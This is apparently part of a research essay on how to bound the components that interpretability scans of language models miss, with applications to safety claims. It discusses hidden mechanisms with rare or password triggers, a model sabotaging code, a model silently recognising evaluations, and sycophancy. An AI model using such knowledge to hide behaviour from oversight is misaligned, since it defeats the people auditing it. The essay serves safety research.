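Suppose the scan has discarded a million candidates. The researcher picks 3,000 of them at random, tests each one exactly and finds that none is relevant. If a share q of the discards were relevant, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − q)^3,000. This chance falls to 5% when q is 0.1%, so the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the discards are relevant, which could still be about 1,000 candidates.

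In the running example, the scan found 50 relevant candidates and missed another 50, so its recall was 50%. A random sample of 3,000 discards would contain none of the missed candidates 86% of the time. Such a sample would still allow for up to 1,000 missed candidates, so the researcher could claim only that recall is at least about 5%.

Stronger claims take many more tests, even if every sample is clean:

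| Claim, with 95% confidence | Discards to test, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 misses | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 100 misses | 29,500 |
| Fewer than 10 misses | 259,000 |
| No misses | 950,000 |

The last row follows from the case where the scan missed only one important component. A random sample of 94% of the discards would leave that component out 6% of the time, so the researcher has to test 95% of them to be 95% sure of finding it.

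Choosing the tests more cleverly doesn't help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that any valid procedure for ruling out m misses among N discards has to test on the order of N/m of them, even if it uses earlier results to choose each test and has already tested the whole shortlist. A simple random sample needs about as many. The theorem covers procedures that test one candidate at a time and assume nothing about where the misses are, so a researcher who wants to do better has to test several candidates at once or make an assumption about where the misses are.

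### Sampling by scan score

Most misses plausibly lie just below the cut, so the researcher can divide the discards into bands by score, called strata, and test a larger share of the candidates in the higher bands. Suppose 45 of the 50 misses in the running example are among the 10,000 discards with the highest scores. Testing a random sample of 13,000 discards would find fewer than one miss on average. Testing all of the top 10,000, plus a random 3,000 from the rest, would find at least 45.

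Stratifying the sample helps to find misses, but it weakens the guarantee about how many remain. A clean random sample of 13,000 would have limited the misses to about 230. A clean sample of 3,000 from the lower band limits them only to about 990, because all the remaining misses could be in the band that the researcher sampled most thinly.

The scores also help estimate the number of misses. With 3,000 tests in this example, the estimate from a simple random sample has a standard error of about 130. Splitting the tests equally between the top 10,000 and the rest reduces the standard error to about 60. Because the researcher samples at random within each band, the estimate remains unbiased even if the scores are worthless, though it would then be less precise than one from a simple random sample.

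### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have used checks like these for years. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, and reviewers read from the top until they decide to stop. They then often draw a random sample from the unread documents. Lawyers call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion", which is the same as the false nondiscovery proportion. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes a common version of the check called "accept on zero", in which the review ends if the sample contains no relevant documents.

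The test is popular because relevant documents are often rare. Measuring recall on a random sample of the whole collection then takes a burdensome amount of reading, according to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. But a precise estimate of elusion can leave recall very uncertain. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and lawyers developed "an odd fixation" on that sample size. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) object that the margin of error for recall is several times larger. They write that a sample of this size "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

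An elusion test also misses relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and left four million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Samples of the documents reviewers read then suggest that only 225,000 of those marked relevant actually are, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant are relevant too. On these figures, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

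Real reviews have shown similar gaps. ACEDS reports a 2024 comparison in which the elusion method gave a recall of 94%, while samples from all the groups gave 65%. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the figures were 100% and 64%, respectively. The ACEDS article was written by someone who advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but the courts in two large US cases, about Uber and insulin prices, also refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

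When a researcher tests a language model on too few prompts, the verification can wrongly reject a relevant candidate, just as a reviewer can make a mistake. The random check should therefore include candidates that the researcher verified and rejected, and test them again on new prompts. It should also include everything that earlier stages removed. Grossman and Cormack point out that recall multiplies across stages, so three stages with recall of 70%, 80% and 75% have a combined recall of only 42%.

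Grossman and Cormack also warn that reviewers can be biased if they know how earlier reviewers classified the documents. This bias matters less for activation patching because the method produces a number, provided that the researcher fixes θ, the metric and the prompts before seeing the results.

### Patching random subsets of the discards

The limit of about N/m tests does not apply when one test covers thousands of candidates. Kramár and colleagues use such tests in a diagnostic for their AtP* scan. It gives the quantity B defined earlier, an upper bound on the largest missed effect:

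1. Set aside the top K candidates from the scan. The rest are the discards.
2. Choose a prompt pair at random, and put each discard into a set with a small probability p.
3. Patch the whole set in one run and record its effect on the metric.
4. Repeat this m times with new sets.
5. For each discard, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it. If effects are additive, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the discard's own effect.
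6. For each discard, test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ. The test statistic is (θ − |difference|) / standard error, and a large value is evidence against the hypothesis.
7. Take the largest p-value among all the discards. If it is at most 1%, conclude with 99% confidence that no discard has an effect of θ or more.
8. Find the smallest θ that passes. This is B.

Suppose θ is 0.1 and every difference has a standard error of 0.01. A discard with a difference of 0.05 lies five standard errors below θ and passes easily. One with a difference of 0.09 lies only one standard error below, so its p-value is 16% and the whole list fails. If 0.09 is the largest difference, B is 0.09 + 2.33 × 0.01, or about 0.113.

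Statistical tests usually start from the hypothesis that an effect is absent, and with too little data they fail to reject it. Here the starting hypothesis is that an important candidate was discarded, so too little data leads to a large B instead of false reassurance.

### Why a million tests need no correction

A researcher who looks for the best result among a million tests has to correct for the number of tests, because some will look impressive by chance. The diagnostic instead certifies the list only if every discard passes. If one discard has an effect of at least θ, the researcher can wrongly certify the list only if that discard passes, which has a probability of at most 1%. The other 999,999 tests can't raise this probability, because they can only make the list fail.

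This argument requires a fixed set of discards. If a few discards fail, the researcher can verify those, but should collect new runs before certifying the rest. If 20 of the original discards were relevant, each had up to a 1% chance of passing, so with the same data, the chance that at least one remains on the certified list could be as high as 20%.

A longer list still requires more data, because all the irrelevant discards have to pass the check too. With a million noisy estimates, some will be more than four standard errors from zero by chance alone, so the standard error has to be small enough that even those estimates lie clearly below θ.

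### How many runs the diagnostic needs

Consider a single prompt pair with additive effects. The result of each run is the sum of the effects of the discards in the set. Because each discard is in or out at random, it adds p(1 − p) × I(n)² to the variance of the result. The total variance is p(1 − p)‖I‖², where

‖I‖ = √(sum of I(n)² over all discards)

A given discard is in about pm of the runs and out of the other (1 − p)m. The variance of the difference between the two averages is therefore about

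p(1 − p)‖I‖² × [ 1/(pm) + 1/((1 − p)m) ] = ‖I‖²/m

so the standard error is ‖I‖/√m, whatever the value of p.

If the discards' own effects are far below θ, the largest of the N differences is about √(2 ln 2N) standard errors, by the same reasoning as for the highest irrelevant score in a scan. The 2 is there because noise can push an estimate in either direction. For that discard to pass, θ must be a further z standard errors higher, where z is 2.33 for 99% confidence. Solving for m gives

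m ≈ (‖I‖/θ)² × (z + √(2 ln 2N))²

Suppose there are a million discards, each with an effect of θ/100. Then ‖I‖ is √1,000,000 × θ/100 = 10θ, and the number of runs is

m ≈ 100 × (2.33 + 5.39)² ≈ 6,000

Testing discards one at a time on the same prompt pair would take 950,000 runs to rule out every miss with only 95% confidence. The number of discards again has little effect on the diagnostic if ‖I‖ stays the same, and 2.7 billion discards would need about 8,100 runs.

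The size of ‖I‖ matters much more, and a good scan keeps it small. If the scan leaves one candidate with an effect of 50θ among the discards, ‖I‖ rises to about 51θ and the number of runs required rises to about 155,000. That candidate would stand out clearly after about a thousand runs, and the researcher could then move it to the shortlist and start again. A poor scan therefore means the diagnostic needs more runs, but the bound remains valid.

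The researcher can estimate ‖I‖ from a short pilot, because the standard deviation of the results is √(p(1 − p)) × ‖I‖. With p = 1% and ‖I‖ = 10θ, the results would typically vary by about θ from run to run.

These figures are for one prompt pair. If the researcher draws a new pair for each run, the discards' effects also vary with the prompt, so each I(n)² in the sum for ‖I‖ becomes the average squared effect over the prompts. If this raises ‖I‖ from 10θ to 50θ, the number of runs required rises from 6,000 to about 150,000. Patching of any kind may also have a larger effect on some prompts than on others, which adds further noise, although less when p is small.

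### Published bounds and their assumptions

Kramár and colleagues applied the diagnostic to Pythia-12B, treating everything outside the top 1,024 candidates as discarded, and calculated bounds at 90%, 99% and 99.9% confidence. Their exhaustive tests let them compare these bounds with the largest effects the scan had actually missed. In one of the two examples they discuss, the scan had missed a fairly large effect, and the bound fell to about that size reasonably early. In the other, which averaged over many prompt pairs, the scan had missed nothing large, and the bound kept falling as they added runs.

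The diagnostic saves the most computation in cases like the second example, where verifying 1,024 candidates on each of 120 prompt pairs takes about 123,000 runs. The diagnostic needs only one pair per run, and here it took substantially less computation than verifying the shortlist.

All these bounds depend on additivity. Kramár and colleagues proved that if only pairs of components interact, the estimate for discard n has a bias of

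p × (sum of the interactions between n and the other discards)

Many tiny interactions can add up to a large bias. Suppose a discard has an effect of 0.15, and patching any one of a million others reduces this by 0.00001. The interactions add up to −10, so with p = 1% the bias is −0.1. The estimate is then 0.05, and the diagnostic may wrongly certify that no discard has an effect above 0.1. Repeating the diagnostic with a different p would show whether the estimates depend on it. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each discard then appears in fewer runs, and even with p = 1% it appears in only about 60 of the 6,000.

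Keeping p small also hides redundant components. If discards A and B can each produce a behaviour worth 1 on their own, a set that contains A also contains B only 1% of the time. The estimate for A is then 0.01, even though patching both together would remove the whole behaviour.

The t-test also requires the noise in the averages to be close to normal. Kramár and colleagues found that it usually was. They suggest a bootstrap test, which resamples the recorded runs instead of assuming a distribution, as a safer but slower alternative. The 99% confidence level depends on the noise only out to about 2.33 standard errors, so noise in the far tails mainly affects the size of B.

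B limits only the average effect of each discarded candidate over the chosen prompts, so a discarded candidate can still have a large effect on a few of them.

### Patching all the discards together

The quickest check is to patch all the discarded components at once, which takes one run per prompt pair however many there are. If the output hardly changes, the components that the scan kept are sufficient for the behaviour on those prompts. The check can also reveal redundancy that doesn't show up when components are tested singly. If components A and B can each stand in for the other and the scan discarded both, patching them together removes the behaviour. But if the scan kept A and discarded B, the output stays the same and the check doesn't reveal B.

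This is the largest possible group test, and it has the same weaknesses as smaller ones. Large effects can cancel and leave the output unchanged, and many tiny effects can add up to a large change. Cancellation would be impossible if patching more components never reduced the total effect (monotonicity), but language models do not always satisfy this condition.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found clear exceptions. They studied six published circuits, defined by the connections between components. Researchers had built two of them into small transformers and discovered the other four in trained ones. For two circuits, patching the whole model did less damage than patching only the circuit. This happened on the familiar task of choosing a name and on "greater-than", in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year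 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The pattern disappeared when they set components to zero instead of using values from a contrasting prompt. On the name task, as they removed more connections from the circuit, its behaviour also became alternately more and less like the full model's. They attribute this to mechanisms such as the heads that make the right answer less likely.

Shi and colleagues turned the idea of a complete circuit into formal tests. Two of them concern what the circuit leaves out:

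- **Equivalence:** patch everything outside the circuit. On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should then be about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** patch the circuit and leave everything outside it intact. If the circuit contains the whole mechanism, the scores that remain should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.

The two synthetic circuits passed both tests. None of the four discovered circuits passed the equivalence test, and only one, a small circuit for continuing repeated sequences, passed the independence test. For the other three, the parts outside the circuit still carried information about the task. Yet all four circuits were much better than chance. The name and greater-than circuits matched the full model more closely than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Outperforming random circuits is therefore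 weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

Even in these tests, two components can cancel each other out on the same prompt. Both tests also start from the hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data show otherwise, and almost any circuit would pass with a small enough sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real defect.

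Patching a random half of the discards in each run makes cancellation less likely to go unnoticed. For example, two discards with effects of +0.3 and −0.3 end up in different halves about half the time, so the results vary between runs even if the total effect is zero. If effects are additive, the standard deviation of the results on one prompt pair is ‖I‖/2, and no single effect can be larger than ‖I‖. Suppose 30 runs have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then ‖I‖ is about 0.04 and, if the results are roughly normal, at most about 0.051 with 95% confidence. At that bound, no discard would have an effect larger than 0.051, however many discards there are. This shortcut works only if ‖I‖ is below θ. When ‖I‖ is 10θ, as in the earlier example, the researcher needs the full diagnostic. Interactions are also a greater concern when patching half the discards at once than when patching 1% of them.

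### Looking at the results more than once

All the confidence levels so far assume that the researcher decides how much data to collect before seeing any of it. In practice, people often look at the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied.

Lewis and colleagues describe how this goes wrong in legal review. If an elusion sample contains a relevant document, reviewers read further down the ranking and draw a new sample, repeating this until a sample contains no relevant documents. Suppose 0.1% of the discards are relevant and the extra reading barely changes that. Each sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no relevant documents, so there is a 40% chance that this happens at least once in ten samples. The final sample still appears to support a claim with 95% confidence.

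Their own method avoids the problem by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Before the review begins, they sample documents at random from the whole collection until they have, say, 14 relevant ones. The review then continues until it has found all 14. At any fixed point where the review has found less than 80% of the relevant documents, the chance that it has found all 14 is below 0.8^14, or 4.4%, so they can claim 80% recall with 95% confidence. With 50 relevant documents in the sample, the review can stop after finding 45 of them. A scan could use the same method by extending its shortlist until it includes all the sampled relevant candidates. But if only 100 in a million candidates are relevant, finding 14 by random testing takes about 140,000 tests.

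A few planned looks at the results add relatively few runs to the diagnostic. A researcher who plans ten looks can allow an error probability of 0.1% at each, which keeps the total at or below 1%. This raises z from 2.33 to 3.09 and the number of runs required from about 6,000 to 7,200.

For an unlimited number of looks, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that every one of them contains the true value. The researcher can then stop at any time and for any reason. The simplest version allows an error probability of δₙ after n runs, where

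δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

The probabilities δₙ add up to δ over all sample sizes n. For results between 0 and 1, the interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the average. After 2,000 runs with δ = 5%, this distance is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same type of interval when it is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

Asiaee's second version gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. For each possible average μ, it calculates the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets on whether the next result Y will be above or below μ:

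capital after n runs = product over all runs of [ 1 + λ × (Y − μ) ]

The gambler chooses each bet λ using only the earlier results. If μ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. The interval contains every μ for which the capital has not reached that level. In 500 simulated evaluations on an image-recognition network, Asiaee checked the results after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

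Asiaee measured how many runs each method needed on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. Each run restored the circuit's clean values in a contrasting run and recorded how much of the behaviour returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 13-head circuit, the betting method took 102 runs to show that average recovery was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. Showing that it was at least 0.95 took 357 runs with the betting method, while the simpler method had not shown this after 2,000.

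A researcher who picks the best-looking of K components should divide the error probability by K, as Asiaee recommends. Showing that every discard in a fixed set is below θ does not require this division, for the same reason as in the diagnostic.

Asiaee also tested whether sampling more often where failures seem most likely reduces the number of runs needed, weighting the samples to keep the estimate unbiased. In a borderline case on the image network, random sampling took a median of 1,217 samples to show that a simplified model matched the original at least 90% of the time. Sampling focused on where earlier failures had occurred took 3,800. As with strata, a method that looks for failures is not necessarily good at ruling them out.

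These intervals account for sampling error and repeated looks, but a high certified recovery does not mean the discarded components are unimportant. In Asiaee's experiment, three name mover heads were enough to certify a recovery of at least 0.95 after 840 runs. The known circuit for this task has 26 heads, so a search that stopped there would have left out 23 of them.

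## What a bound on misses contributes to a safety claim

A bound on missed effects describes one behaviour on one set of prompts. A company that wants to release a model needs a broader conclusion, for example that the model has no mechanism for a particular harm. Suppose testers notice that a coding model writes less secure programs when a request mentions a competitor. Researchers scan a million components for the cause, verify the top candidates and disable the ones responsible. Their metric is the score of an insecure line of code minus the score of a secure one. They then run Kramár and colleagues' diagnostic on the components they did not verify and conclude, with 99% confidence, that none has an effect of 0.1 or more.

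The company would like to announce that the model no longer has a mechanism for writing insecure code on purpose. The researchers' result supports this only if six premises are true:

1. The candidate list includes the parts that the mechanism uses.
2. The metric changes whenever the mechanism acts.
3. The prompts include the situations in which it acts, often enough to affect the average.
4. At least one part of the mechanism has a noticeable effect when researchers overwrite it alone.
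5. Effects below θ do not add up to a dangerous one.
6. No discard has an effect of θ or more.

The diagnostic addresses only the last premise. More runs would make that one more certain, but they would do nothing for the other five.

### The candidate list and the metric

A list of learned features probably omits most of what a large model represents. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the list covers at most 3% of the concepts. If a mechanism used five concepts chosen at random, there would be an 86% chance that none of them was on the list.

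A list of every attention head and neuron has no such gap. Many researchers still prefer features because of the superposition hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can use a complete list and still understand most of the neurons on it, though a mechanism could still consist of many understandable neurons that each have a small effect.

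The metric can be too narrow even if the list is complete. The metric in the example compares one specific insecure line with one specific secure line. If the model knows ten ways to make a program insecure, a component that promotes the other nine may have no effect on the metric. A suitable metric for deception is hard to find. "The tests passed" is a lie only if the tests failed, so a high score for that sentence does not indicate deception.

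### Rare triggers

The third premise concerns how often the mechanism acts. Suppose one component raises the score of the insecure line by 10, but only on one request in a million. Its average effect is 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001, which is one ten-thousandth of θ. The component would be dangerous even though the bound was correct. If the model handled 100 million requests a day, the component would act about 100 times a day.

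A sample of 3,150 prompts has a 0.3% chance of including at least one that triggers this component. For a 95% chance, the researchers would need about three million prompts. They would also have to look at the largest effect on any single prompt, because the average would still be tiny. The diagnostic is even less likely to catch the component, because each run patches only some of the discards. If each run uses a new prompt and patches 1% of the discards, an average of one run in 100 million will patch this component on a prompt that triggers it. A 95% chance of at least one such run would require about 300 million runs, compared with 6,000 for the bound on average effects.

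Even these figures hold only if the test prompts resemble real requests. No sample of ordinary prompts would contain a trigger such as a password that only an attacker knows or a date that has not yet arrived. The model may also recognise a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A mechanism that stays inactive whenever the model suspects a test would have an average effect of zero in a scan whose prompts raised that suspicion.

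Researchers have also tried to estimate how often rare behaviours occur without finding the components behind them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples those more often and corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the rare output's probability from the tail. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

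Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with larger models and realistic harms. They estimated the probability of a harmful response to each query in a small test. The highest of these probabilities rises fairly predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could forecast the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many queries. This works when some ordinary queries come closer to producing the harm than others. It may fail when the harm is triggered by a password, because every query without the password may look equally safe.

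### How the result changes with the prompts

A search can find different components when the prompts change, even if no rare trigger is involved. Researchers found that EAP-IG, a standard gradient-based method, returns significantly different circuits for different samples of prompts from the same pool. Wu and colleagues later drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each set. Their own method made the circuits more stable without making them any less faithful to the full model.

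The choice of comparison prompts also affects which circuit a search finds. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a test on Gemma-2-2B that changed only these prompts and kept the target prompts fixed. In a search for the features behind toxic text, switching the comparison to ordinary web text produced a second circuit, and the two circuits shared only 7% of their combined connections. Yet the two circuits led to similar ways of steering the model, with similar effects on its behaviour.

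The result was worse for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the comparison text did not share that format, the method could not separate features for sycophancy from features for multiple choice, and steering with what it found had no effect. A company could easily mistake a failure like this for evidence that the model has no sycophancy mechanism.

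Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a simple copying task. After seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model has to continue with "D". They used common words in some prompts and rare words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The search removed each connection if patching it changed the output by less than a threshold. Prompts with common and rare words led to different circuits, but so did repeated searches with words of similar frequency.

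The researchers tested each circuit on the other kinds of prompt and found no reliable sign that the model used different computations. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words also helped with common words. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search picks one of many circuits that do the same job.

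This is partly reassuring, because a new component found in the next search is not necessarily a new danger. But disabling the circuit found in one search may leave another route to the same behaviour. The tests could also reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A computation that the model uses on one prompt in a thousand would be far too rare to show up.

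Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of evaluating circuits makes them look more complete than they are. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A company relying on this test might think its researchers had found the whole mechanism when the selected connections could hardly do the task.

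Some differences between prompts are real. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others, who found that prompts for the name task fall into families with different circuits. The same name mover head can carry entirely different internal signals in different families, though its general role stays the same. An explanation of a component that holds for one template may therefore be wrong for another.

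### Components that matter only together

The fourth premise fails when components can replace each other, as GPT-2's name mover heads and their backups do, because the bound applies only to the effect of each component on its own.

The fifth premise fails when many weak components act together. Suppose the unsafe behaviour raises the score of the insecure line by 5, and θ is 0.1. Then 51 discards that each contribute 0.099 could produce the whole increase, and so could a million that each contribute 0.000005. A million discards with effects just under θ would add up to almost 100,000 if they all acted in the same direction, or typically about 100 if their signs were random. No realistic metric could move by 100,000, so a limit of 0.1 on each discard places no useful limit on the combined effect of a million.

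Researchers can estimate the combined effect of all the discards from the diagnostic's existing runs. If effects are additive, the average result of a run is p times that combined effect, where p is the share of discards patched in each run. With p = 1%, a combined effect of 5 gives an average of 0.05. In the earlier example with 6,000 runs, the standard error of that average would be about 0.001, so the researchers would easily notice the effect. They should report the average as well as the bound. Positive and negative contributions can still cancel in the average, and the calculation does not cover interactions.

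One result suggests that weak activations contribute little on ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for the fifth premise, but because loss is an average, the model's predictions might still have changed a lot on a few prompts. Also, if the weakest activations belong to different neurons at different tokens, the result does not identify a fixed 92% of neurons that researchers could safely ignore.

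### Combining the premises

Each premise might be false, and the argument needs all six. The figures below are only for illustration:

| Premise | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The list is complete | 10% |
| The metric captures the danger | 5% |
| The prompts cover the cases that matter | 10% |
| Single effects reveal the mechanism | 10% |
| Small effects do not add up | 5% |
| The statistical bound holds | 1% |

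By the union bound, the chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the individual chances, 41%. The researchers can therefore be only 59% confident that the whole argument works, although the diagnostic's confidence level is 99%. If the six possible failures were independent, the figure would be 65%. It could be as high as 90% if the failures always occurred together, but the researchers would need a reason to believe that.

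Raising the diagnostic's confidence from 99% to 99.9% would lift the total from 59% to only 59.9%. Better prompts that halved the risk in the third premise would lift it to 64%. The diagnostic's 1% risk of error is a long-run rate that follows from the design of the test, provided that the test's assumptions hold. The other five figures are judgements, and two careful researchers could disagree about them by a factor of five.

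If a premise is false, the scan might have missed a danger, but the model is not necessarily dangerous. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the mechanism is still present, and that a harmless model always passes. Passing lowers that chance to 4.4% if the whole procedure would detect the mechanism 59% of the time, and to 0.1% if it would detect it 99% of the time. The real detection rate may be lower than the premises suggest, because a mechanism that earlier tests missed is more likely to act rarely or have backups.

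A model can also be dangerous in more than one way. If a company runs separate scans for 20 behaviours, each with a bound at 99% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 80% confidence that all 20 bounds hold. Bringing this back up to 99% requires 99.95% confidence in each bound, which raises the diagnostic's requirement only from about 6,000 runs to about 7,500. But if each scan also has a 10% risk of using the wrong prompts, those risks add up to 200%, and the union bound no longer guarantees anything.

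### What other certificates guarantee

Researchers have developed other certificates for circuits, which guarantee different things:

| Certificate | Guarantee | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the largest missed effect | No discard has an average effect above B on prompts like those tested | Rare effects, joint effects and other kinds of prompt |
| *Certified Circuits* | The same components stay in or out after a limited number of changes to the dataset | Whether the right components are in |
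| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, input version | The circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every input in a region | Inputs outside the region |
| *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, patching version | The circuit's output on chosen inputs stays close to the full model's, whatever values the discards would take on inputs in a region | Other inputs, and values from outside the region |

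In *Certified Circuits*, Anani and colleagues address the instability of circuit searches. Their method can use any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search includes each component.
3. Certify a component as "in" if the search would include it with probability above a cutoff τ, and as "out" if the search would exclude it with probability above τ. Both decisions allow for sampling error.
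4. Make no decision about the others, and leave them out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions then stay the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Their standard settings for vision models are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1, so the circuit is certain to survive a change to one example. On larger datasets, they reached values of r up to 59. With τ = 0.95, r = 59 requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time, so the original dataset must be large enough for the search to work on the remaining 1%.

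A stable decision can still be wrong. Attribution patching can rank an important head too low, and if it does so on nearly every subset of the data, this method will certify the head as "out". The method also leaves out undecided components to make the circuit smaller and more stable, but a safety researcher worried about misses should add them to the list for verification.

The circuits' accuracy does not show that they are complete either. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 network identified 7% correctly, while the certified circuits identified 94%. Each circuit was specific to one class of object and was tested only on images of that class, so a bias towards that class would have raised its score. Whatever the reason, the circuits and the full network disagreed on most of the images, so the components outside the circuits must have a large joint effect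 on what the network does. Anani and colleagues also warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives much stronger guarantees. Hadad, Katz and Bassan join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that their verification software can check. The guarantees hold over a region containing every input within a small distance of the chosen images. The patching version comes closer to checking the discarded components. It proves that the circuit's output stays close to the full model's when the discarded components are set to the values they would have on any input in the region. Because these components all change together, the proof covers rare combinations, redundancy and accumulated small effects among them, as long as their values come from inputs in that region.

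The experiments also show that a circuit can match the network on sampled inputs without matching it on nearby ones. Circuits that agreed with the network on sampled images stayed close to it throughout the region around those images in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the verified circuits did so in every case. The networks were small vision models, and each verified circuit took about 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for a circuit found by sampling.

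Even if verification software could handle a large language model, researchers would still have to choose the region of inputs to verify. For a photograph, small changes to the pixels form a natural region. Dangerous prompts, however, may have nothing in common with the prompts the researchers started from, and a proof about the region around one prompt would not apply to a password outside it.

### Whether interpretability can provide reliable evidence of safety

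Amodei and Nanda disagreed in 2025 about how much assurance researchers can expect from studying a model's internals. Amodei argued that behaviour alone is poor evidence about a model that may be deceptive, since a deceptive model would behave well when observed. He hoped for a brain scan for models with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power, and was willing to bet strongly that the field would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

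In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) agreed that behavioural tests have serious flaws, but replied that interpretability has equally serious ones. Its tools make errors, and superposition makes the internal parts hard to separate. He had previously held the view he was criticising. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability, and did not expect either approach to reach it without a breakthrough. He said that large numbers of AI researchers might change this, and that he could not predict what they would discover.

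In one of his objections, Nanda asks how a researcher could prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. In the discussion of his post, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations covered no more than 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they were meant to explain. The suggestion would also fail if the deception came from a combination of parts that each seemed harmless.

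Nanda still considers interpretability useful as one of several safeguards, because it may catch problems that other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss only 4%. If the internal check catches nothing that the tests overlook, the two together still miss 10%. The value of a bound on missed components therefore depends partly on whether the scan fails in different cases from the other tests. A scan that uses the same prompts as the behavioural tests will probably miss many of the same problems.

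Both companies' research teams have since moved towards more practical aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work, and now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

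Lindsey's reasons partly support Amodei. Nanda had suggested that reading a model's written reasoning was an easier way to make early progress on safety than interpretability. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, safety teams have a greater need for evidence from inside the model, even if that evidence is not highly reliable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such evidence, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. As 2027 approaches, this is well short of the reliable detection Amodei hoped for.

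### Blind audits as measurements of recall

Researchers can measure how often a whole investigation succeeds by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it. Such an audit tests all six premises at once, because the investigators must choose the components, metrics and prompts themselves. Its success rate is a form of recall, measured over planted problems instead of relevant components.

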